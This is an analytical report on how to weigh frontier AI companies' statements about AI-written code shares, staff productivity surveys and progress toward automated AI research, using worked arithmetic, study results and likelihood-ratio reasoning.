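# Reading frontier AI companies' statements about products and automated AI research as evidence

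## What the companies say, and what question it helps to answer

Frontier AI companies are the few firms, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their employees now use these models to help build the next ones. Since 2025, the companies have spoken publicly more and more about how far this has gone, giving the percentage of code written by AI, staff survey results, scores, declared milestones and forecasts. Governments, investors and researchers read these statements for signs that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Nearly all the public evidence on that question comes from the companies themselves, which have a financial and reputational stake in the answer.

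As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, could be misread to mean that Claude was writing itself, but Anthropic had counted lines of software. What that count shows about automated AI research depends on what else goes into making a model.

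### How a frontier model gets built

AI research and development is all the work of making a new model, and it divides roughly into engineering and research. Engineering covers the code, the clusters of chips that run it, and the long training runs in which a model learns from data. Research covers choosing what to try and interpreting the results. Anthropic divides its own work this way, and so does *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025.

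Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mix of training data would make the next model better at mathematics. Somebody has to decide whether the idea deserves computing time, design a small test, assemble the data and write the code, start the run and fix it when it crashes, work out whether the result is real or due to chance, and persuade colleagues to put the change into the main training run. These steps follow the six phases in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a catalogue of over sixty tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The phases are decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

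Merged code belongs mostly to the build phase, but that phase takes a lot of time. Eight AI researchers whom Epoch AI interviewed for a 2024 study said that forming hypotheses is quick and implementation is slow, and that both are crucial. So a company could hand most of its coding to AI, benefit substantially, and still depend on people to choose experiments worth running.

AI currently seems to contribute more to engineering than to choosing research goals. Toner and colleagues see the clearest value of AI in engineering tasks, especially coding, and Anthropic reports that Claude still falls well short of people in choosing goals. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds a rare breakdown by phase, sorting the output of its researchers' coding agents (AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input) into Epoch AI's categories. Output grew in every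 category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. This measure somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because planning decisions take far fewer words than programs and would make up a small share of the text even if agents did most of the planning.

### Three questions behind one headline

The 80% figure measures how much of one type of work AI does. It doesn't measure how much faster employees work because of AI or how much faster AI models improve as a result, though many readers will assume it measures the latter.

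Suppose an engineer spends two days of a five-day week writing code, and an agent takes over 80% of the writing. That saves her at most 1.6 days, less any time she spends reviewing the agent's code. If review took no time, she would do five days' work in 3.4, so her staff speed-up, or how many times more she produces with AI than without it, would be just under 1.5. This assumes that she keeps doing the same mix of work. If faster coding lets her take on projects she would otherwise have skipped, the speed-up is harder to calculate. The progress speed-up, or how many times faster AI capabilities improve because AI helps to build AI, would be smaller than her staff speed-up because her experiments still have to wait for the same chips.

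Anthropic has published a number for each question, and the numbers are far apart. Alongside the 80% share of code, the median respondent in a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, an estimate Anthropic expects is somewhat too high. On progress, the company wrote in its documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was then withholding from the public, that doubling the overall pace would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, disputes that statement in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It doubts that employees were working four times faster, and it also thinks a speed-up not much above fourfold would be enough to double progress.

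The numbers do constrain one another. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, grants that eight times more code is not eight times more research, but argues that under standard economic assumptions, Anthropic's growth in code still implies that its staff have sped up by a factor of more than two. Others at METR disagree with him. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judges that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress much. OpenAI similarly concedes that overall progress probably won't keep up with its own figures.

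The progress speed-up gets so much attention because better models could accelerate AI research, which would produce even better models sooner. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, which then do the same. The idea goes back at least to 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that a machine smarter than any human would set off an "intelligence explosion".

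Current usage of "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) is looser than the definition. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary describes it as an AI system improving itself with little to no human help, which leaves room for a few people in the loop. Anthropic uses the term for a system that develops its successor with full autonomy, and says it is not there yet. OpenAI presents its data on everyday agent use as part of its "progress toward RSI", a phrase that could describe a company that has just started or one that has almost reached RSI.

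People still disagree about whether the loop would compound at all. Some participants at the Georgetown workshop expected automation to build on itself until people were no longer involved. Others expected the gains to fade, or thought that tasks AI cannot do would keep slowing the rest.

### The kinds of statement

Most of what companies say on the subject takes one of these forms:

- Shares of code. AI generates half of the new code at Google, by its parent company's count, which Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026).
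- Staff estimates, such as the fourfold output in Anthropic's poll.
- Automation scores. Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% six months earlier, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*; "leads" means that it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.
- Products and projects built by AI. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of software error, work that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years, as Anthropic recounts.
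- Declared milestones. On September 6, 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern".
- Safety determinations. A company's safety policy may set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it must strengthen its safeguards, and the company then states whether a new model has reached it. It often does so in the model's system card, the document on capabilities, tests and risks that comes out with the model. Anthropic's sentence about doubling the pace of progress is from one of these.
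- Forecasts. OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Code shares and automation scores help show how much of the work AI does, and staff estimates help show how much faster people work. A finished project shows that AI completed a task at least once, though the company usually picked the example afterwards. Only the safety determinations directly address the pace of AI progress, and they rely on weaker evidence. METR (2026) reviewed a determination that Anthropic made in February 2026 and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI research could accelerate well before AI does all of it.

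This lopsidedness arises because lines of code are easier to measure than progress. Epoch AI calls the resulting habit of extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure "streetlighting". Chan and colleagues likewise find little data on the consequences of automated AI research, as opposed to its extent.

### How far a statement should move a reader

A statement is evidence for a hypothesis to the extent that a company would be more likely to make it if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the statement if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying a reader's earlier odds on the hypothesis by this ratio gives the odds the reader should hold after seeing the statement.

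A reader might give a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, to the hypothesis that AI has at least doubled the pace of progress at some company. The company then announces that AI writes most of its code. The reader guesses that the probability of this announcement would be 90% if progress had at least doubled and 60% if it had not, since AI can write a great deal of code without doubling the pace of progress, and the announcement helps to sell coding tools either way. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so the odds rise to 1.5 to 4 and the probability rises from 20% to about 27%.

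If the reader had put both probabilities at 90%, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 20%, because a statement that a company is equally likely to make whether or not a claim is true is not evidence about the claim. If the second probability were 9% instead, the ratio would be 10 and the probability would rise to about 71%. All these inputs are guesses, as they will be in real cases. The exercise is useful because it makes the reader put a number on how likely the company would be to say the same thing if the claim were false.

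This argument doesn't assume that anyone is lying. The 80% figure can be exact and still be weak evidence about the pace of AI progress. The ratio also depends on which two hypotheses are being compared, so the same figure is strong evidence against the view that Anthropic's engineers barely use AI.

The growing share of automated tasks does much less to settle the dispute over recursive self-improvement. Toner and colleagues found that people who expect an explosion and people who expect a plateau could each explain the other side's evidence. The first group sees the growing share as a sign of momentum. The second replies that the tasks automated so far are unusually easy to specify and check, so fast progress on them just means reaching the plateau sooner. Both groups expected the share to grow, so its growth has a likelihood ratio close to 1 between their views.

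A company's silence is also evidence. Under the reader's first set of guesses, a company whose progress had doubled would have a 10% chance of saying nothing about its code, and any other company would have a 40% chance. Silence would then lower the reader's probability that progress had doubled from 20% to about 6%, a bigger change than the announcement produced. Real silences are harder to interpret because companies have other reasons to say nothing.

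### Why so much rests on the companies' word

The Georgetown workshop looked into those reasons, among other topics. Toner and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that public information about automated AI research depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Companies often have little incentive to put effort into collecting the data. The data they do collect may be commercially sensitive, since how a company uses its own models in research can be part of its lead over rivals. They may also share data selectively, for instance to support a story that attracts investment. The report lists indicators that companies could disclose, but the transparency rules it examined, in the European Union and California, did little to require such disclosure.

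Outsiders can test models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Chan and colleagues point out that these mostly cover software engineering, and that nobody knows how directly a score translates into productivity inside a company. Outsiders mostly can't run even these tests on a model that the company has not released. Redwood Research complained that about the only direct public evidence on how much Mythos Preview was accelerating Anthropic's work was a staff survey, and that Anthropic had published almost no detail on how it ran the survey.

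AI companies have released more information about their work since January. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic promised in May 2026 to publish more detail on how AI tools had sped up its work. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported that in September the company released the first of a set of measures it plans to update regularly. OpenAI published its own measurements the same month and argued that the law should require companies to publicly track progress toward recursive self-improvement. However, the companies still choose what to measure and what to release.

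The statements have some basis in fact. Toner and colleagues write that private conversations, at the workshop and elsewhere, confirmed that heavy use of AI inside these companies is real and not just marketing. Some workshop participants worked for the companies, so this evidence is not fully independent, but they were speaking in private and had less reason to promote their companies.

A reader can check an announcement in a fixed order. The first step is to identify what the company counted, including which code, employees or tasks, and who did the rating. The reader can then work out what the count implies for the staff speed-up, and what that implies for the progress speed-up, writing down each assumption. The third step is to ask what the company stood to gain or lose by speaking, because that largely determines how likely it was to make the statement even if the claim is false. The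 reader can then look up how earlier statements of the same kind turned out, and finally find out which parts of the claim anyone outside the company has confirmed.

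## Shares of code written by AI

When a company says that AI writes 80% of its code, the percentage depends on what the company counts as code and what it counts as written by AI. To interpret the percentage, a reader needs to know the unit (lines, characters or whole changes), which codebase the company looked at, how it decided that AI had written something, and who accepted the code.

Suppose an engineer merges 1,500 lines of code in a week in ten pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before the code enters the shared codebase. An AI agent wrote 800 of the lines and she typed 200. A non-AI tool generated the other 500, for example by listing the outside software her program needs. The agent contributed to all ten pull requests. It also wrote 2,000 lines of scripts that she ran once and deleted.

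For the same week of her work, the company could report that AI wrote 53% of merged lines, or 80% if it leaves out the automatically generated ones. The share rises to 93% if it also counts her throwaway scripts, and to 100% if it instead counts pull requests that involved AI.

### Why Anthropic's figures differ

Boris Cherny, who runs the team behind Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, wrote in January 2026 that AI had written 100% of his code for over two months. He put the figure for the rest of the company at "pretty much 100%". *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson gave a company-wide figure of 70% to 90%.

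Even if exact, Cherny's first number is weak evidence about Anthropic as a whole, because it describes one engineer, who leads the team that makes the tool. The spokesperson's range covers the whole company but is wide. The share of code not written by AI would be three times as large at 70% as at 90%.

In a footnote, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains why the 80% figure is lower than the public estimate by the company's leaders that Claude writes 90% or more of the code. The leaders' estimate includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Both can be true, just as 80% and 93% were both true of the engineer above, but they are easy to mix up. For example, The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* has the leaders' estimate in its headline and the 80% in its text.

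| Figure | When | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2026 | One engineer's own code |
| 70–90% | January 2026 | The whole company, no definition reported |
| 90% or more | Cited in *When AI builds itself* | All code, including scripts and experiments |
| Over 80% | May 2026 | Merged production lines attributed to Claude |

The table's rows count different things, so the apparent fall in Claude's share over time is not evidence of a real decline. Measured by merged code alone, Claude's share rose from the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025 to more than 80% within about fifteen months of the launch.

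An outside estimate from October 2025, the middle of that period, shows how much the definition matters. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It estimated that AI wrote around 50% of merged lines, and that the share would be closer to 90% if the count included any code that was at all useful, such as scripts that run once. Changing what counts as code moved the estimate by about as much as the following seven months of AI progress did. Both figures are informed guesses, based partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees.

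Anthropic calls its 80% figure conservative for two reasons. Its system for attributing code misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude include automatically generated code and other material that no person typed. Both points suggest that people wrote less than 20% of the merged code, although Anthropic doesn't say how much less.

The 80% figure could also be too high as a measure of Claude's contribution, because AI may use more lines than a person would for the same job. If Claude used twice as many, its 80% of the lines would account for only 67% of the work. Nobody outside Anthropic has the data to say which of these corrections is larger.

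### Google and Microsoft

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on an earnings call in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code (Fortune, 2024). By April 2026 he put the share at 75%, up from 50% the previous autumn, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*.

Google's 2024 statement was about "new code". A company's existing code may be decades old and mostly human-written, so having AI write a quarter of all its code would be a far larger achievement. ITPro's *Google CEO says more than 25% of the company's code is now AI-generated* misreported the statement as being about a quarter of Google's "internal source code".

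Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* gave a formula for a figure like this. It divided the number of characters that programmers accepted from AI suggestions by the total number they accepted or typed. The formula leaves out pasted text, so a programmer who accepts 50 characters, types 50 and pastes 100 has an AI share of 50%, even though AI supplied a quarter of the text added. Google's formula also counts code when a programmer accepts it in the editor, while Anthropic counts code that has been merged.

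This formula was designed for autocomplete, which suggests the next few words or lines as a programmer types. It fits poorly with agents that write whole files. It is unclear whether Google still used the formula for the 75% figure. If the company changed its method, some of the rise from 25% may come from that change.

Company incentives can also raise the share. Google has tied the use of AI tools to performance reviews in some cases, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. An employee whose review depends on using AI has a reason to use it for tasks they could have done just as quickly by hand.

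Microsoft has said less about how it measures this. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI was generating about 30% of the company's code, but Nolan gives no definition for the figure. Microsoft's 30% and Google's 75% are hard to compare because the companies made these statements a year apart and may have used different units.

Google is unusual in publishing both a code share and an estimate of the benefit. In *14 ways Googlers use AI to work smarter*, Google reported that AI helped generate 30% of new code and that AI support had increased engineering velocity by an estimated 10%. The 10% includes help with code review, testing and moving code between systems, as well as writing code. Google's tools have improved since then, so the same ratio may not hold at a 75% share, but the two figures show that a large share of code can come with a modest gain in speed.

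Independent research on public code found a similar gap. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognize AI-generated functions in the Python programming language. They estimated that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions in the United States. According to Futurum Group's *100% AI-Generated Code*, the associated productivity gain was only 3.6%, and all of it went to experienced developers.

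### Who wrote the code, and who accepted it

Outsiders measuring AI's share of code have to infer who wrote it, and their choice of method can greatly change the result. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked for traces of AI tools in open-source projects from 224 organizations that work on AI. By the end of the period studied, 17% of pull requests contained such traces. This is a minimum, since programmers can paste in AI-written code without leaving a trace. The gap between 17% and Anthropic's 80% therefore doesn't show that Anthropic uses AI five times as heavily as everyone else.

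Readers are more likely to overlook how the code was accepted. Pichai's statements specify that engineers review and approve the AI's code, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113* treats that qualifier as more interesting than the 25% figure. The share is evidence that AI produces code good enough for a professional to accept if an engineer has read and approved every line, but it is weaker evidence of quality if another AI system did most of the reading.

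At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge. The company also reports that human review has become a bottleneck, but it gives no figure for how much of the merged code a person has read.

In the open-source projects, someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that had no trace of AI. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated this gap, which suggests that a few very active accounts caused it.

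### Eight times as much code

Anthropic also reports that the amount of code its engineers merge has grown about eightfold, but it uses two different baselines in the post. In the opening, it compares the amount of code engineers ship per quarter with the amount they shipped "from 2021-2025". In the body, it compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024.

These can't both be exact, because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and then rose during 2025, so an average that includes 2025 is a higher baseline than 2024 alone. From Anthropic's chart, Kwa puts output in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.5 times the earlier level. If no other quarter of 2025 was higher and each year counts equally, the 2021–2025 average was at most 1.3 times the 2024 level. Eight times the 2024 level would then be at least 6 times the 2021–2025 average, which is still a large increase.

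The figure may also not describe the typical engineer's output. The opening of the post refers to what engineers ship "on average" and the body to "the typical engineer", but a few people can raise an average a lot. Cherny reported shipping 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before. If a small group works like that, the average could reach 8 while most engineers are well below it. Anthropic averages over "active contributors", meaning everyone who has written code for the codebase in the past twelve months. An influx of occasional coders from other departments would normally lower the average, and their departure would raise it. Kwa doubts that such a departure explains the increase.

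Anthropic concedes that the figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity, not quality. One likely cause is wordier code. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they could not, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83 leaves an increase of about 4.4 times.

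That correction is rough, since it comes from ten people using much older models. Kwa also argues that wordiness can't explain most of the recent growth. Output per person went from 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and then to 8. He says that AI already wrote most of the code when this growth began, and that the newer models are not much wordier than the ones they replaced.

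The other likely cause is code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for viewing long-running agents and redoing all of a project's statistics as a single sanity check. Anthropic reports that Claude does work that would not have happened otherwise, such as building exploratory tools and doing long-postponed cleanup. Some of this code is valuable, but a line of it is probably worth less on average than a line that an engineer thought was worth writing by hand.

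Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write. This makes deliberate padding less likely, but it doesn't reduce wordiness or work on low-value projects.

Readers can also use the eightfold figure to check the 80% share. If an engineer merged 1 unit of code in 2024, the figure for the second quarter of 2026 is 8 units. If Claude wrote just over 80% of that, just under 1.6 units are not attributed to Claude. In 2024, nearly all merged code was in that category. So if engineers wrote all of the remainder by hand, they could now be typing up to 60% more code than they did before they had agents.

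That is hard to believe of a company where an employee reports not having written any code for about five months. Anthropic's footnote gives a more plausible explanation, that the remainder contains automatically generated code and some of Claude's lines that the system missed. The share could also be higher, since the figure given is "more than 80%". At 87.5%, the unattributed lines would equal the old total, and at 90% they would fall to 0.8 of it. In any of these cases, the 80% figure does not show that people typed the other fifth.

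By the same arithmetic, Claude's lines now amount to at least 6.4 times the old total, so they account for about nine-tenths of the increase.

### From code to finished software

A high share of AI-written code in what a company merges shows that its staff use agents for routine production work, that the agents' code passes whatever checks the company applies, and that typing code is no longer a large part of an engineer's job.

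The share of code written by AI doesn't show how much effort people spent instructing the agent and correcting its work, or whether anyone needed the code. It also becomes less informative as it rises, because it can't go above 100%. Cherny's own share reached 100% in late 2025, and he gave the same figure for the whole of Claude Code at a Fortune conference in June 2026. Over roughly the same months, output per engineer at Anthropic more than tripled.

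Outside the AI companies, researchers have studied whether more code leads to more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They combined public activity with Microsoft's usage records to find when each developer started using an AI tool. They compared each developer with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, which reduces the risk that the comparison group was privately using AI too.

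The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task on their own. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three, where 1 means no change.

| Stage of the work | Output after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
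| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%, but part of that gap comes from how the researchers built the estimate. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that they calculated no effect on releases for the agents that work on their own, because those agents can't release software directly. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, so it is fairer to compare 140% with 30%, which is still a large gap.

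Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the stages that people still carry out, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. Extra code adds little when nobody is free to do that work. In four app marketplaces, they also found more new apps, but no increase in the use of new apps during the apps' first three months.

The developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the study can't completely separate the effect of AI from the effect of starting a busy period. Counting releases also doesn't measure how much each one contains. The main difficulty in applying the study to AI research is that it doesn't cover software that companies use only internally, which includes most of the code for training models. Such code doesn't have to find customers, so it may lose less of its value between being written and being used. Its equivalent of a release is a useful experimental result, which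 has its own bottlenecks, such as computing time.

A second study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), covers a mid-sized business software firm where AI's share of the code was about as high as at Anthropic. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and used colleagues whose AI use had not changed as a comparison group to account for other changes at the firm.

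By April 2026 the firm labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, and active developers were producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Some of that increase may have had causes other than AI. After adjusting for changes that affected the whole firm in a given month, the researchers' main estimate of the increase was 1.46 times. They are more confident that AI raised output than about how much it did.

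The researchers estimate that lines changed per developer at this firm rose about 2.2 times, while Anthropic reported 8 times with a similar AI share, though the firm measured that share in pull requests and Anthropic in lines. A share of 80% or 90% is therefore compatible with very different increases in output. The firm's total pull requests rose to 2.09 times the old total, but only 10% of them had no AI label. Pull requests without the label therefore fell to about a fifth of the old total, so AI there mostly took over work that people used to do by hand.

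The extra pull requests seem to be substantive, since the median size of a pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines and the number of new features and bug fixes per developer rose faster than the total. But the share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

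He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That measure would not reveal slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. They also note that none of their checks measures what the added code accomplishes. They regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, because the firm had set no limits on spending for AI tools and had many new code projects, where the gains were largest.

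Researchers have started to look for units that are harder to inflate than lines of code. Epoch AI took the merged changes in the public codebase of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each one without AI. On a small but growing fraction of the days they worked, contributors produced changes that would together take such an engineer more than 24 hours, according to these estimates. Wordy code should inflate this measure less than it inflates a line count, but the measure depends on the judgment of AI models and still counts unneeded work in full.

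## Employees' estimates of how much faster they work

Asking people is the quickest way to estimate how much more they produce with AI than without it. Anthropic has done this for several of its models, and the typical answer rose from about twice as much output in late 2025 to about four times as much in March 2026. The company also changed whom it asked and how, so better models may not explain the whole rise.

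### Anthropic's surveys

To help assess Claude Opus 4.5, which it released in November 2025, Anthropic had 18 technical employees spend more than two hours trying the model on their own AI research and development tasks. Most of them came from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code at the company. They took notes and then estimated how much the model raised their productivity. The median estimate was a gain of 100%, or twice the output. The mean was 220%, or 3.2 times the output, because some estimates were much higher than the rest.

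For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 employees, whose estimates ran from 30% to 700%. The median was again 100%, and the mean was 152%. Without one answer of 700%, the mean of the other fifteen would be about 115%. (The missing answer that METR objected to was in this survey, on a different question.)

The March 2026 poll about Claude Mythos Preview had 130 respondents from across the research teams, about as many as the 132 people Anthropic surveyed for a 2025 study of work at the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports a wide spread of answers with a geometric mean of roughly 4. A geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n answers, so very high answers raise it less than they raise an ordinary mean. Answers of 1, 4 and 16 have an ordinary mean of 7 and a geometric mean of 4.

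| Model | Respondents | Median output | Mean output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18, mostly heavy users of Claude Code | 2 times | 3.2 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 employees | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 130 from research teams | About 4 times | About 4 times (geometric) |

The two earlier medians are imprecise. If 18 respondents were a random sample of the staff, the usual 95% interval for the median would run from the fifth-lowest answer to the fifth-highest, a range that contains more than half of the answers. With 130 respondents, the interval would contain less than a fifth of the answers. People who agree to answer a survey aren't a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger in both cases.

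If anything, the change in respondents should have lowered the median. Anthropic first surveyed a group of heavy users and later its research teams at large, and METR (2026) found in a survey of 349 technical workers that people who use AI more report larger gains. The median still doubled, which suggests that staff did notice a big improvement. But Anthropic's description of the Opus 4.5 survey doesn't specify a baseline, and some respondents may have compared the new model with the AI tools they already had. In that case, their gain over working without AI was more than twofold, and the later rise was smaller than it looks.

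### What "four times" refers to

The March poll compared employees' output using Mythos Preview with their output using no AI, so the fourfold increase they reported includes any gains they already had from earlier models. If they were already producing twice as much with Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview doubled their output again. The poll covered the kinds of projects employees would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work they took on only because AI had made it easy.

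Anthropic thinks the figure is somewhat too high because many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or the finer points of the definition, and because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The company does endorse the claim that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work multiple times faster than they could without AI. This claim is weaker than the median because it covers only some of the staff and only their core work, and it gives no number. Anthropic has since published more about the poll's method in the system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.7.

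Redwood Research considers a more demanding reading of the fourfold figure, in which Anthropic would be equally happy with its current situation or with one where nobody had AI but every technical employee got four hours of work done in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research doubts that the gain in this sense is fourfold and guesses, with low confidence, that it is about 1.55 times. This estimate and an employee's claim that their coding projects go four times faster could both be true, because the employee's claim covers only coding projects.

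### Checking estimates against measurements

METR tested developers' estimates in a randomised trial published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had saved them about 20% of their time.

The slowdown itself is out of date, because the trial used AI tools from early 2025, but the gap between belief and measurement may still be informative. The developers thought that tasks with AI took 80% of the time they would have taken without it. The true figure was 119%, about one and a half times as much. If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same proportion, their fourfold speed-up would shrink to about 2.7. It would shrink further if the error stayed the same in percentage points, which METR puts at 40 on average.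 A person who reports a fourfold speed-up believes that tasks take 25% of the old time, and adding 40 points makes that 65%, a speed-up of only about 1.5.

There is no good way to choose between these corrections. As far as METR knows, the trial is the only study that collected both estimates and measurements of the same quantity from the same people, and it had 16 participants. Other surveys have tended to find larger gains than experiments, but most of the experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, so better AI could explain some of the difference.

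METR's follow-up trial in late 2025 suggested a speed-up this time, but a selection problem made the results less reliable. Some developers had become reluctant to work without AI and kept certain tasks out of the trial. AI probably helps most with the tasks people least want to do by hand, so leaving those out would make the measured speed-up too small.

Even cooperative developers will choose tasks differently in a trial like this, because they know they may be randomly assigned to work without AI. METR suspects that this affected both of its trials. It also expects such trials to get more expensive, because as AI improves, doing tasks without it takes more extra effort.

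### Why the estimates go wrong

To estimate a speed-up, an employee has to imagine how long last month's work would have taken without AI. Someone who hasn't written code by hand for five months has little recent experience to base this on. The developers in METR's first trial had an easier comparison to make, since they had just done similar tasks with and without AI, but they still thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

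METR's survey from February to April 2026 shows that these judgments are inconsistent. METR asked how many months respondents would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, and what fraction of that value they would have produced last month without AI. Someone who answers two months to the first question should answer one half to the second, but the answers were noticeably inconsistent. METR also asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to hire as a replacement. It expected these numbers to be higher, because splitting work among several people is inefficient, but they weren't clearly higher.

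Another error arises because AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week on tasks that AI makes ten times faster, such as coding, and half on tasks where it doesn't help. With AI, she can do the same work in 22 hours, which is 1.8 times faster. Now suppose she still works 40 hours and splits them equally between the two kinds of task. Her 20 hours with AI produce what would have taken 200 hours without it, so the whole week's work would have taken 220 hours. If she compares that with the 40 hours she worked, she will report a speed-up of 5.5.

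Both numbers are correct, but 5.5 greatly exaggerates her contribution if the extra coding is less important than the coding she used to do. If each extra hour's worth of coding is a fifth as valuable as the coding she used to do, the total value of her work is now 1.9 times what it was. METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys tend to think about the tasks they do now, which would push them towards answers like 5.5. The March poll's condition about projects people would have worked on regardless should have reduced this error, if respondents noticed and applied it.

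The error can be very large when nobody would have done the work otherwise. An engineer estimated that 800 software fixes by Claude, all shipped in one month, amounted to four years of work. Counting that as a speed-up would give a factor of 48, but Anthropic lists the fixes among the work that wouldn't have happened without Claude, so they didn't save anyone four years.

METR tried to separate the two effects by asking about speed and value in different questions. It defined value as whatever the respondent, their team or their leadership would find valuable. The median estimate was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, across three versions of the value question. METR considers value closer to what matters for AI research, but concedes that respondents find it harder to think about.

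Who answers a survey also affects its estimates. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and about 70% of all participants were paid. People who respond to such a request may be unusually interested in AI. This problem was worse in the Opus 4.5 survey, because most of its respondents came from a list of Claude Code's heaviest users.

Extreme answers are especially doubtful. METR examined seven people who, in answer to two or more of its questions, claimed that AI had made their work at least ten times more valuable. It could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others described things that METR didn't think current agents could do. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this showed an increase in quantity more than in value. METR couldn't judge the claims of the remaining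 two.

Respondents to Anthropic's March poll also had five weeks at most to get used to Mythos Preview, because the company first made an early version widely available to staff on February 24. In the first weeks, employees claimed several times that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic looked into these claims and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. The company mostly followed up on positive claims, so it may have missed contributions that staff underrated.

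Anthropic's employees are also rating their own company's product, and many of them presumably own shares in it, which could raise even honest estimates. However, METR's participants, recruited largely from GitHub, universities, X, and METR's own staff and contacts, gave a median speed-up of 3 with the AI tools they had. If people outside Anthropic estimate 3, loyalty to Claude probably explains only a modest part of the Anthropic employees' estimate of 4. The comparison is imperfect because half of METR's participants regularly used Claude Code and may have liked it too.

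METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier trial and corrected their estimates. They may instead have overcorrected, and their work may also suit AI less well.

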